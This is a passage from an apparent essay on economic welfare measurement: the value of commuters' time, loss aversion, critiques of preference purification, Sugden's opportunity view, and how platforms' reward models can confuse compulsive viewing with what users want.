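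Governments already use estimates of this kind. *The trade-off between money and travel time* (De Borger and Fosgerau, 2008) presents a model in which the value of time without loss aversion is the geometric mean of what people would pay to save time and what they would accept as compensation for losing it. For the commuter, this is √(10 × 40) = $20. Denmark's official study of the value of time and the 2015 study behind Britain's official values both used this approach with conventional choice models. To make the same correction, a neural network would need data on each traveller's usual trip, which many travel datasets leave out.

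The correction is justified only if loss aversion is a mistake. Oprea's experiment supports that claim for some choices, since people appeared loss-averse even when they had nothing to lose. But a commuter who has arranged childcare around the fast train may have good reason to mind losing an hour more than they would enjoy gaining one. The choices are the same whether loss aversion is a mistake or a reasonable preference. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem, and a more accurate network would not solve it.

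Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the whole approach. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. Psychology gives us no reason to think that such an agent exists. Someone may want whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria display, without making any error of reasoning. Better reasoning would not tell this person which one they "really" prefer. Similarly, the $20 need not correspond to anything in the commuter's mind. The commuter wouldn't pay $20 to save an hour and wouldn't accept $20 as compensation for losing one.

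Sugden's alternative is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people. On this view, the railway should run both trains if enough passengers will pay for each, and let people choose. A learned reward would still help forecast ticket sales, but nobody would have to treat it as a measure of welfare. Sugden's approach is less helpful when a government can't offer both options, as when it must decide whether to build a railway line.

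Conflicting choices are also a problem for companies that learn from what people click and watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to make its users happy but knows only how they use it. Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a side that looks ahead. A person may watch videos for three hours because they are excellent or because it is hard to stop, and a reward model trained on viewing time would give both kinds of video the same high score. Maximising that score could leave users worse off.

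Their model suggests what evidence to look for, though it isn't about loss aversion. If commuters refuse to pay an extra $25 at the ticket machine but happily pay the same difference when they choose a season ticket a month ahead, the refusal may be an impulse that a planner should ignore. If they refuse both times, the planner has a better case for counting it.
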